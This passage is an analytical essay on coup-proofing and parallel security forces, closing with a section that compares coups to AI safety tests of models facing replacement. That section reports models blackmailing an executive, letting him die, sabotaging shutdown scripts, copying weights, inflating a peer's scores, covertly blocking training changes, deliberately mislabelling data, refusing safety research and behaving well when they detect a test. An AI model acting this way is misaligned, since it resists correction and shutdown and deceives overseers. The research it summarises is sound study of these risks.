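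A sample of coup attempts is also likely to understate the importance of coordination problems. If an army officer never dares to approach the head of the presidential guard, there is no attempt to study, whereas resistance appears only once a coup has begun. The sample therefore contains only cases in which the plotters had solved enough of their coordination problems to act, or thought they had.

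Some evidence suggests that this bias is modest. If parallel forces routinely stopped plots at the planning stage, countries with them should see fewer coup attempts, but according to Hamilton College's summary of De Bruin's article, counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts. The sixteen cases are therefore reasonable evidence that resistance matters, and probably that it matters more than coordination once soldiers are on the streets, though they cannot show how much more.

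The sample's 25% success rate is not directly comparable with the rate of about 50% for coups worldwide. The difference between them would measure the effect of parallel forces only if the sixteen cases were a random selection of coups against such forces.

### Keeping the ruler out of the plotters' hands

Resistance may be enough to stop a coup if it keeps the ruler free until help arrives. In November 1960 rebel officers surrounded the palace of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, and took the radio stations, the army headquarters and the airport. His presidential guard kept them out of the palace, which gave two loyal army divisions time to reach Saigon and surround the rebels.

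President Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a much larger parallel force, a militia of about 30,000, but no separate presidential guard. In August 1975 two army battalions led by junior officers drove into Dacca. Some soldiers broke into his house and killed him while others surrounded the militia's posts.

Data on 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 suggest that these examples are fairly typical. With other factors held constant, plotters had an estimated 28% chance of capturing the ruler if there was a presidential guard outside army command, and 56% if there was not. Attempts that captured the ruler had about an 84% chance of success, against 25% for the others. Generals were more likely than other plotters to capture the ruler, but a guard reduced their chances too, from 69% to 39%.

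These estimates cover only guards that already existed when the coup began, so they do not show whether creating one is safe. They also exclude attempts in which the guard itself joined the plot. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well guards defend rulers, but it overstates the protection a ruler can expect from having one. Plotters may also avoid well-guarded rulers unless they have some special advantage, but a further test that allowed for this did not change the main result.

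Capturing the ruler does not guarantee a coup's success, since the Panamanian rebels held Noriega for most of the morning and still lost. The Kenyan attempt fits the general pattern, because the rebels never got near Moi and they failed. But that may not be why they failed, as the army had already beaten them by the time Moi returned to Nairobi that evening.

### What armed protection can cost

An armed counterweight to the army makes a coup harder, but it also makes an attempt more likely to escalate into a longer fight, according to The Strategy Bridge's account of De Bruin's research. She found that coup attempts are not especially likely to lead to civil war in general. Her example of escalation is the Dominican Republic, where the 1963 coup was bloodless but the 1965 coup became a civil war.

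But a parallel force does not always fight. In 1965 the Dominican plotters captured the head of government, Donald Reid Cabral. Members of the National Police, which was supposed to counterbalance the armed forces, either joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds.

Parallel forces may also make civil war more likely even without a coup. Jonathan Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) studied 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, using a score for the number of ground forces able to counter a coup. He estimated that a country with a score of one had a 1.1% chance of a new civil conflict in a given year, compared with 5.9% for a country with a score of four. He argues that rulers weaken the regular army to protect themselves and then lack a good army when rebels appear. This process differs from a coup that escalates, so his figures do not measure the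 risk in the Dominican example.

The protecting force can also take power itself, as when Niger's presidential guard led the 2023 coup (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026). *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* argues that elite units gradually acquire the best equipment, strong internal loyalty and a belief that they are the state's main protectors, until they feel able to act without civilian approval.

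Their main example is Benin, where members of the army's special forces attempted a coup on 7 December 2025. The unit had led the fight against jihadist groups in the north, so it was an elite part of the military, not a force built to watch the army. Its men seized the national television station and took senior officers hostage, but failed to capture President Patrice Talon. At least one civilian died. Loyal troops defeated them within hours with help from Nigerian air strikes and a rapid intervention by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, so it is hard to know whether Talon's own forces could have saved him alone.

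## What the cross-national statistics show

To estimate how often parallel forces provoke or defeat coups, researchers need data on years without coup attempts as well as years with them. De Bruin collected such data over several years and mentions more than 2,200 sources. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) presents the resulting State Security Forces dataset as a way to compare forces across states and within them over time. The dataset covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, according to *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (Jin 2024). De Bruin's 2018 article used a smaller sample.

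### How the data record a parallel force

The dataset sorts forces into types such as presidential guards, secret police, militarised police and militias. A military unit counts as a counterweight if it is based within 60 miles of the capital and is outside the regular military chain of command. The distance limit matters because a coup can end within hours, before a force a day's drive away could reach the capital.

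Earlier researchers had mostly measured counterbalancing with the Military Balance, a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Some included army and marine troops in their measures, which makes it hard to tell a divided army from one that faces a rival force. Jin notes that other scholars had also questioned whether the survey's figures were accurate and consistent enough to compare countries.

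De Bruin's rule is clearer, but applying it still depends heavily on dates. Nkrumah's guard began inside the army, so it should not count as a parallel force in 1960. The coup against him falls in the year after the guard's creation only if that creation is dated to July 1965 rather than 1963.

Iraq fits yearly data even less well. Its National Guard lasted only from February to November 1963, so a model that uses forces created in one calendar year to predict coup attempts in the next would miss the coup against it. Mali's militia was too old to count as new. Of the three coups that best illustrate the danger of a parallel force, then, only Ghana's could add to a first-year pattern, and only if the later date is used. Any such pattern must come mainly from other countries.

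### De Bruin's findings

De Bruin reports three results in the 2018 article:

- Coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.
- Counterbalancing does not go with fewer coup attempts.
- Creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year.

The first result is about what happens once a coup attempt has begun, so it can be tested only on the fairly rare years with an attempt. Every country and year in the data can help test the other two, which are about whether anyone attempts a coup.

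The army's strength is unlikely to explain the first result. If countries with weak armies tended to have more parallel forces, their coups might fail because the plotters were weak too. But De Bruin found that military strength correlated only weakly with coup success and with counterbalancing, according to The Strategy Bridge.

The second and third results are compatible because most parallel forces in any given year are old. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 country-years with a parallel force, and only 50 of them fall in the year after a force's creation. If the risk of a coup attempt is 5% in the other 950 and almost twice that in these 50, the overall rate is only 5.2%, so a researcher who looked only at whether a country had a parallel force would hardly notice the increase.

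The lack of deterrence is harder to explain, because officers should be less willing to attempt a coup once a parallel force can defeat them. Perhaps established forces do deter some officers, but resentment of those forces leads others to try, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Or perhaps rulers with the most dangerous armies build the most parallel forces. In that case the forces could be preventing many coup attempts without making the countries that have them look safer than the rest.

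### From odds to a ruler's risk

The third result is about odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a ruler has a 5% chance of facing a coup attempt this year, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Doubling the odds gives about 0.105, which corresponds to a probability of 0.105 / 1.105, or about 9.5%.

The ruler's chance of losing power is the chance of an attempt multiplied by its chance of success. For illustration, the table assumes that a new force doubles the odds of an attempt and that an effective parallel force cuts an attempt's chance of success from 50% to 30%. Neither number is De Bruin's estimate.

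| Ruler's position | Chance of an attempt this year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of losing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parallel force | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| New force, not yet ready to fight | 9.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| New force, ready at once | 9.5% | 30% | 2.9% |
| Established force | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The starting figures are realistic for an average country. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, a rate of about 4%. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, found a higher rate using the Cline Center's data, which also include attempts to displace the leaders of another branch of government. At least one attempt occurred in 839 of 10,764 country-years, or 7.8%, and an attempt succeeded in 376 of those 839.

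In this example, a new force that can't yet fight nearly doubles the ruler's risk of being overthrown. Even a force that is ready on its first day leaves the ruler at slightly higher risk that year than having none. To offset the risk it adds in the first year, a new force would have to cut a coup attempt's chance of success to about 26%.

A ruler who plans to stay for a long time might still think a new force worth the risk, but counterbalancing is a poor choice for one who expects to leave office soon. If the force takes a year to become effective, the ruler's chance of being overthrown within two years is 6.2% with it and 4.9% without it. The cumulative risk with the force falls below the risk without it during the fourth year, and over ten years the figures are 16.9% and 22.4%. If an established force cuts a coup attempt's chance of success only to 40%, the ruler has to wait until the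 sixth year for the cumulative risks to become equal.

However, few rulers who build a parallel force are in an average position. A frightened ruler has much more reason to want a guard than a secure one, and doubling the odds of a coup attempt also adds far more to the frightened ruler's danger. If a ruler already has a 20% chance of facing an attempt this year, doubling the odds raises it to 33%, an increase of 13 percentage points instead of the 4.5 for an average ruler. If half of all attempts succeed, the chance of being overthrown rises from 10% to almost 17%.

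### Which kinds of force carry the risk

De Bruin's book also breaks down the results by type of force. According to The Strategy Bridge, new popular militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces have no statistically significant relationship with that risk.

The same review classifies Nkrumah's force as a presidential guard, so the best-known coup against a new parallel force belongs to a category in which De Bruin found no clear danger. De Bruin's results also seem to suggest that rulers should build a guard or a police force and avoid militias. A guard would look especially attractive, since *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* found that presidential guards make plotters less likely to capture the ruler.

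New forces may raise the risk of a coup attempt even where a study finds "no statistically significant relationship". Coup attempts are rare, and dividing new forces by type leaves fewer cases in each group. Suppose that rulers created 40 new presidential guards and the normal risk of an attempt was 5% a year. About two attempts would follow in the next year if the guards had no effect, and about four if they doubled the risk. But four or more attempts would occur by chance about 14% of the time even if the guards had no effect, so a researcher who saw four could not confidently tell whether the guards had doubled the risk or were harmless.

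Showing that new militias are more dangerous than new guards requires a direct test of the difference between their effects. A significant result for militias and a non-significant one for guards is not enough, because the two effects could still be similar. For example, if new militias multiplied the odds of a coup attempt by 2.2 and new guards multiplied them by 1.7, the first estimate might be statistically significant and the second not.

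If the pattern is real, it is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of preventive coups. Under that theory, officers should most fear the forces that would most reduce their chances of winning a later fight. A well-armed guard or police unit near the palace should alarm them most, and a crowd of party volunteers less. An intelligence service might have no troops able to fight in the capital, in which case it isn't a parallel force in the sense used here.

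The theory can still apply to intelligence services if officers fear arrest more than defeat in battle, as Mali's officers seem to have. Militias may also cause more resentment, because creating them implies that soldiers are politically unreliable and that untrained civilians can do part of the army's job.

Reverse causation could also explain the result on intelligence services. A ruler who hears that officers are plotting is quite likely to set up a new service to identify them. If those officers then attempt a coup, the data will show the new service preceding the attempt, even though the plot came first.

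### Did the new force cause the attempt?

De Bruin acknowledges in her book that the data on new forces in general cannot rule out another explanation. Leaders at greater risk of a coup may be more likely both to counterbalance and to face an attempt, whatever they build. She thinks counterbalancing does cause attempts, but she could not find evidence to decide between the two explanations.

The figures could link new forces to coup attempts even if the forces had no effect. Suppose that a country is calm in nine years out of ten, with a 2% risk of an attempt, and tense in the tenth, with a 14% risk. If rulers create half of all new forces in tense years, the average risk after a new force is 8%. If the remaining years have the usual mixture of calm and tension, their average risk is 3.2%. New forces would then appear to multiply the odds of an attempt by about 2.6.

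Controlling for tension would solve the problem if researchers could measure it. They can measure economic growth, regime type and the time since the last coup attempt, which probably capture some of it. But datasets seldom include the rumours that reach the president's office, and these may influence a ruler's decision on whether to create a guard force more than anything researchers can measure.

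The statistics could also understate the danger of a new force. Jin describes a disagreement among researchers over whether rulers coup-proof when a coup becomes more likely or when it becomes less likely. Sudduth's work on purges supports the "less likely" view. If that view also holds for parallel forces, rulers create them when the risk of a coup is already falling, which would hide some of the danger the forces add. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* describes a tendency to counterbalance after failed coups, which fits either view.

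The bias has no obvious direction, and it may differ between types of force. Perhaps rulers set up intelligence services in a panic but wait for quiet periods to create presidential guards. That alone could produce De Bruin's results by type, even if officers felt the same about both forces. This is only a guess, but it means a ruler should be careful about treating those results as advice.

### What would be a better test

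Researchers could learn much more if they knew the month a ruler announced each new force, the month it left army command and the month it could first fight. If new forces provoke preventive coups, the risk should jump after the announcement and fall once the force is ready. If rulers are just reacting to trouble, the risk should already be high in the months before the announcement. Yearly data can hide the difference between these patterns, especially for a force like Iraq's National Guard that came and went within one year.

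This would not be conclusive, because officers often hear of a plan before the public does. If coup risk rose just before an announcement, the ruler might have been responding to a plot, or the officers to a leak. A useful dataset would therefore include forces that rulers planned but never formed, such as most of Nkrumah's extra guard battalions, but those are much harder to find in the records.

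Another approach is to look for forces whose timing had little to do with the local risk of a coup. For example, a foreign government might promise to equip armed police in several countries, then deliver late to some because of its own budget problems. Researchers could compare the countries that received the equipment on time with those that had to wait. If coup attempts rose only where the police were about to become stronger, the rulers' fears would be a poor explanation for the rise. The delay would have to be unrelated to unrest in the receiving countries, but donors often delay shipments because they are worried about a coup.

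Inherited forces partly meet this test, because a colonial government chose them before the new ruler had any quarrel with the army. But they can't show what happens when a ruler creates a new force. They are more useful for studying the protection an established force provides.

Researchers would also need reliable records of foiled plots, which counts of coup attempts leave out.

### Why other studies reach different answers

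Studies of counterbalancing disagree about its effects partly because they measure different things. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Jonathan Powell (2012) concluded from global data for 1961 to 2000 that counterbalancing effectively deters coup activity. According to Jin, however, Powell found no significant relationship between the number of effective ground-combat organisations and either coup attempts or their outcomes, while the presence of paramilitary forces was associated with fewer attempts and a lower rate of success.

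Powell used a selection model, which accounts for plotters choosing when to act. One equation models whether an attempt takes place and another models whether it succeeds, and the unmeasured causes of the two can be related. Suppose that only unusually well-organised plotters dare to challenge a ruler with a strong guard. Their attempts might succeed as often as anyone else's, and a simple comparison of success rates would make the guard look useless. A selection model tries to correct for this, but it needs good data on factors that affect whether plotters make an attempt but not whether the attempt succeeds.

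Measures of the effective number of forces usually account for each force's size. A common formula is 1 / Σs², where s is each force's share of all the troops. A single army scores 1, and two forces of equal size score 2. An army of 80,000 with a guard of 20,000 scores 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5. Ghana in early 1966 would score only about 1.2, even though its guard dominated the officers' complaints. Guinea's 8,000 militia members and 4,800 soldiers would score about 1.9, if the militia counted as a fighting force. The formula does not account for who commands each force, how well armed it is or whether it is near the capital.

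Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, proposed a U-shaped relationship between the division of the armed forces and the risk of a coup. Dividing the forces should lower the risk until there are about two equally strong organisations, but further division may raise it again. A straight line fitted to this pattern could easily show no relationship, because the fall on one side would cancel out the rise on the other.

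Böhmelt and Pilster's data for 1975 to 1999 strongly supported the U-shape for coup attempts but not for their outcomes. This is almost the reverse of De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing affects success but does not reduce attempts. The periods overlap, so a change in how coups work is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Böhmelt and Pilster studied the balance between rival military organisations, whereas De Bruin counts forces outside army command. A country could have two well-balanced military organisations and no parallel force, or a small but well-placed guard beside a very large army.

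The choice of control variables can matter as much as the measure. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups with data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They used extreme bounds analysis, running more than three million versions of their model to see whether each variable's apparent effect survived when the other variables changed. This method guards against results that appear only with one convenient combination of variables, but it can't fix a badly measured variable or show which way causation runs.

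Gutmann later wrote that this research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups", which he considered consistent with De Bruin's findings. He still wanted old and new measures of counterbalancing compared, particularly to see whether a different indicator would change the result for coup success. His request is reasonable because the case for building a parallel force depends heavily on that result.

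### Measuring coup-proofing as a whole

Jin tried to get around the disagreement by estimating each regime's overall level of coup-proofing, using data on 76 countries from 1965 to 2005. Because this level can't be observed directly, Jin inferred it from sixteen indicators. Eight concerned security forces and came from De Bruin's dataset, six recorded civilians in cabinet posts, and the other two were purges of officers and cuts in military spending.

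The chance that a country shows a particular sign in a given year is

exp[α(Θ + β)] / (1 + exp[α(Θ + β)])

Here Θ is the country's hidden level of coup-proofing, β is how easy the sign is to achieve, and α is how sharply the sign separates regimes with high and low levels. If β is −1 and α is 2, a country with a level of 0 has a 12% chance of showing the sign, and one with a level of 1 has a 50% chance. If α is only 0.5, the chances are 38% and 50%, so the sign is much weaker evidence of a country's level. The model estimates α and β from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance how much weight to give a purge relative to a presidential guard.

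Jin's estimated levels range from about −1.8 to 1.9. Each additional unit is associated with 35% lower odds of a coup attempt in the basic model, and 44% lower odds when he compares each country only with itself over time. After he controls for democracy and income per head, the link remains statistically significant for coup attempts but not for successful coups.

Jin's test of success covers all country-years, including those without an attempt, so it measures a ruler's overall risk of being overthrown rather than an attempt's chance of succeeding. His result therefore need not contradict De Bruin's, although at first sight it is the opposite. In his basic model, the odds of a successful coup fall by 36% with each unit, almost exactly as much as the odds of an attempt, as one would expect if coup-proofing made attempts rarer and had no effect on how they turned out.

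It is also uncertain how much of this is due to parallel forces. Military regimes have the lowest average scores, partly because serving officers often hold their cabinet posts. If officers who take power in a coup are at greater risk of another one, low scores will go with more coups even if parallel forces have no effect. When Jin left out the three indicators for civilian ministers in non-security posts, the negative association between scores and coups appeared only in the models that compared each country with itself. The study is stronger evidence for a link between a whole system of civilian control and fewer coups than for the claim that adding a guard would prevent a coup.

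### A new model with an uncomfortable result

Baker and colleagues went further than most earlier researchers in separating the reasons for attempting a coup from its chances of success. Their model comes from the theory of global games, in which people must decide whether to act together when each has slightly different information. An attempt takes place if potential participants would benefit from removing the regime. Each then gets an imperfect signal of the regime's strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough. The coup succeeds if enough of them join.

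In the simplest version, joining a failed coup brings a loss of 1, joining a successful one brings a benefit of b, and the regime falls if its strength is below b / (1 + b). That threshold is 0.5 if the benefit is 1 and 0.75 if the benefit is 3. A larger benefit can therefore bring down a stronger regime, because each participant expects the others to find it tempting too.

Baker and colleagues' main model assumes that coup-proofing affects a regime's strength but not the benefits of overthrowing it. That assumption would be strange for a new parallel force, which may provoke a coup attempt because it changes what officers have to gain. To check the assumption, they let coup-proofing affect the benefits as well and found an effect close to zero. This agrees with De Bruin's result for attempts against rulers who already have a parallel force. It is much less informative about new forces, because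 the model uses a country's level of coup-proofing, not whether that level has just changed.

More surprisingly, coup attempts against regimes with more coup-proofing were more likely to succeed, because those regimes were weaker. In a simulation based on 398 years with a coup attempt, raising coup-proofing by one standard deviation increased the number of successful coups from 173 to about 200, or by about 15%.

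This could mean that coup-proofing backfires, but Baker and colleagues suggest that governments may adopt it because they are already in danger. They also say that their estimates do not identify causes. The average coup-proofing score was 1.67 in years with a failed coup and 1.72 in years with a successful one, a small difference on a measure with a standard deviation of about 0.65. In the simpler version of their model, the estimate was only borderline statistically significant. Their measure follows Quinlivan's broad idea of coup-proofing, so it does not test parallel forces directly.

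If their explanation is right, De Bruin's result on coup success becomes somewhat more convincing. Rulers in danger would be the ones building parallel forces, so coups against them should succeed more often than average. But De Bruin found that coups against counterbalanced rulers succeed less often, so counterbalancing could protect rulers more than she estimated. The same explanation weakens her finding on new forces, because a ruler already in danger would be more likely to face an attempt with or without a new guard.

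The studies compare as follows.

| Study | What it measures | Link with coup attempts | Link with an attempt's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Forces outside army command | No fewer overall, more after a new force | Less likely to succeed |
| Powell (2012) | Number of effective ground forces | None found | None found |
| Powell (2012) | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely to succeed |
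| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance between military organisations | Fewest with about two equal forces | U-shape not supported |
| Jin | Sixteen signs of coup-proofing | Fewer | Not tested separately |
| Baker and colleagues | Coup-proofing institutions | None found | More likely to succeed |

Only De Bruin's row in the table separates new forces from established ones. The evidence that creating a parallel force is dangerous therefore depends mostly on one dataset, and on a correlation that De Bruin says she cannot fully explain. The evidence that an established force protects the ruler is better, because the case studies show soldiers fighting for rulers and two of the statistical results in the table also support this conclusion.

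## Tests in which an AI model learns that it will be replaced

Researchers who test AI models can control what information a model receives and when, whereas historians seldom know exactly what a group of officers had heard about a new guard or when they heard it. In a typical test, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) works as an agent in a fictional company, where it can read files, send emails and run commands on its own. It finds messages saying that a newer model will soon replace it, and the researchers record what it does.

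Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran early tests of this kind in December 2024. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises the results for OpenAI's o1. Apollo gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it learn from messages that it was not performing as intended and would be replaced. In about 2% of runs, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its successor. Apollo was testing whether o1 could think of such a plan, not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Without the strong wording, o1's attempts to disable its own monitoring fell from about 5% of runs to less than 1%.

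### The blackmail study

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known study in June 2025. It gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's emails. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, adds that the replacement could be an AI agent with different goals.

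Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone lowered the rates but did not bring them to zero.

In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, DeepSeek-R1 let him die 94% of the time, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived". The models faced both a threat of replacement and a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

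Anthropic also tested the two pressures separately. In some runs the company changed its strategy in a way that conflicted with the model's goal, but nobody planned to replace the model. In others the model was going to be replaced, but it learned that its successor would pursue the same goal. Either pressure alone was enough to make some models act harmfully, while models under neither pressure almost never did.

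Many models still resorted to blackmail in the runs where their successor shared their goal. Theorists have long argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep operating, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. But a successor with the same goal would continue the work, and a newer model might do it better. If the models were only protecting their goals, having such a successor should have removed most of their reason for blackmail.

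The models may not have trusted the assurance about the successor's goals, which would resemble the commitment problem between rulers and armies. Or they may have had some tendency to keep themselves running whatever happened to the goal. They may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a character who finds a compromising secret on the day he is dismissed usually uses it. The blackmail rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

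### The threat or the goal

Later work suggests that the model's goal matters much more than the threat. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 workplace scenarios in which they could switch each pressure on or off. The threats included ending the model's contract and replacing the model with another system. They counted a run as scheming if the model covertly pursued a goal it was not supposed to have.

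A threat alone raised the rate of scheming by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal raised it to between 74% and 81% in the four models with reported figures, and adding a threat to the goal made little difference. Threats often led models to write about scheming in their reasoning without acting on it.

One problem with these figures is that the long-term goal was sometimes self-preservation itself. One sample prompt gave a model the goal of making itself so hard to remove that its deployment would continue. A model that follows such a prompt is dangerous, but it is partly doing what it was told.

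The other problem is the automatic judge. On a sample that people had also labelled, it missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision (the share of runs it called scheming that people also called scheming) were both 83.03%. These three results are possible together only if the judge called every run in the sample scheming, so the check gives no evidence that it can recognise innocent behaviour. This matters because the judge found scheming in 22% to 32% of runs with no threat and no special goal. Some of those were probably false alarms, although false alarms alone are unlikely to explain a jump to around 80%.

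Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The company found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, which companies almost never use in practice, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell almost to nothing.

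These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that replacement alone could lead to blackmail. The results may differ because the models had different options. Ruan and colleagues gave models a harmless task that they could finish without scheming, whereas Anthropic said that it had forced its models into "binary choices between failure and harm".

In related tests, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, examined shutdown without a successor. It warned models that asking for the next maths problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Critics suggested that the models were confused by conflicting instructions rather than trying to survive. In a later round, clearer instructions reduced most models' resistance, though Grok 4 still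 interfered about 90% of the time. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again, which is some evidence that the permanence of removal matters.

### Who the successor is

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to decide whether a company should upgrade its AI system. Each model saw the same performance scores twice, once in the role of the incumbent and once in the role of the proposed successor. They measured how often a model argued against the upgrade as the incumbent but for it as the successor, which a model judging only by the scores would never do.

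Thirteen of the 23 models favored whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As incumbents, the models invented costs of switching, but they dismissed those costs when they were playing the successor. The bias was strongest when the successor was less than two percentage points better, which left a reasonable case for keeping the old system. A neutral judge also tended to prefer the incumbent in such cases, but it switched to the successor at a smaller gap than the models did.

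The successor's identity made some difference. The table shows how two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B, responded to different descriptions.

| Description of the successor | Bias without step-by-step reasoning | Bias with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| A fine-tuned version of the incumbent | 67.9% | 16.7% |

The smaller drop in the other version is more convincing than the drop from 33.2% to 16.7%, because the 33.2% figure had a standard deviation of about 15 points across repeated runs.

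Models also favoured their own product lines when Migliarini and colleagues used real names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but endorsed Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, despite Claude's stronger scores. Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with worse scores, so its low rate of bias may reflect a tendency to agree more than good judgement.

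None of these models tried to stop a replacement. They gave biased advice, as a human salesman would if asked to represent first one product and then the other. But the results suggest that a model is more willing to be replaced by a new version of itself than by a rival.

### How newer models behave

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Anthropic thinks the blackmail by earlier models came mostly from their initial training on large amounts of text, and that its later safety training failed to discourage it. That safety training consisted mainly of ordinary chat and included no examples of a model using tools as an agent.

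Anthropic trained a model on examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios very similar to the test, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind each good choice cut it to 3%. Examples of the AI advising a person who faced a dilemma worked just as well, with far less data. This is encouraging because those examples did not resemble the test.

However, a perfect score is less reassuring if the model knows that it is taking a test. Anthropic withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5, the first model in the perfect run, according to a document published with the model and quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. Haiku 4.5 can't have remembered the blackmail scenario from its initial training, which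 Anthropic finished before publishing the study, but the scenario may look artificial.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is far below Opus 4's 96%, so the safety training probably had a real effect, but the model's good behaviour also depended partly on recognising the test.

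Outside testers have also looked for sabotage without using the blackmail scenario. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had four leading models work as coding assistants inside an AI company. The institute found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to work on safety research, partly because of concerns about being involved in their own training. Open refusal is inconvenient for a developer but much less dangerous than sabotage.

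UK AISI has since tested newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It warns that sophisticated models might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties, but that finding concerns the model's general behaviour rather than its response to replacement.

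### Models that protect other models

Some models interfere when another AI system faces removal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) describes tests in which eight models learned about another AI system and their past dealings with it. Doing their assigned work properly would have led to that system's shutdown. No prompt told them to protect it, and Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

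All the models protected the other system at least some of the time. They inflated its test scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a system it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused the task. The presence of another system also affected how the models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when it had information about a peer.

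The 1% figure fits Google DeepMind's finding that models rarely protect themselves unless the prompt stresses a goal, but the 31% figure does not. Song's team does not know why the models did this. The models may have been playing a role, or applying too broadly a rule against harming others.

Lynch and colleagues found that some AI models covertly sabotaged their work when acting as a research agent at a fictional AI company. The company planned to change a model in a way the agent believed would remove that model's ability to withdraw consent to experiments. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly prevented the change while making the work look successful, and it openly intervened in eight more. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so the results don't rank the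 models fairly.

Another of their experiments came close to varying only a successor's values. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an order, and the correct label was "non-compliant". Some of the models read that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the consequence was reversed, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate was 3.3%. When it had a formal option to decline, the model still mislabelled 16.7% of the transcripts.

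Models from other companies mislabelled far fewer transcripts, but the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to care about, such as mass surveillance. Nobody was about to replace the model doing the labelling, so it was not responding to a threat. The mislabelling still shows that what a model expects its successors to value can change what it does now, although here it only put false labels on transcripts.

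### What the tests leave out

All of these scenarios are simulations, and researchers designed many of them to produce bad behaviour. The harmful acts fall far short of seizing power. A model that blackmails one executive might delay its removal by a day, and a copy of its weights on another server does nothing until somebody runs it. Even letting an executive die would not have given the model control of the company.

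Timing is the most serious gap in the evidence on whether an announced successor can trigger a preventive move. In the blackmail study, the shutdown was due the same day, so the model could not compare acting now with acting later. It also had little to lose, because it faced removal whether its blackmail failed or it did nothing. A high rate of blackmail in that position does not show that models hurry because their chances are about to get worse.

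A better test would vary three things independently:

- **The date of replacement.** Some models would learn that a successor was coming tomorrow, and others that it was coming in six months.
- **The successor's goals.** These could match the incumbent's, conflict with them or remain unknown.
- **The chance of success, now and later.** Some models would have a good opportunity that was about to disappear, for instance because they would lose access to a server next week. Others would have the same opportunity for as long as they remained in use.

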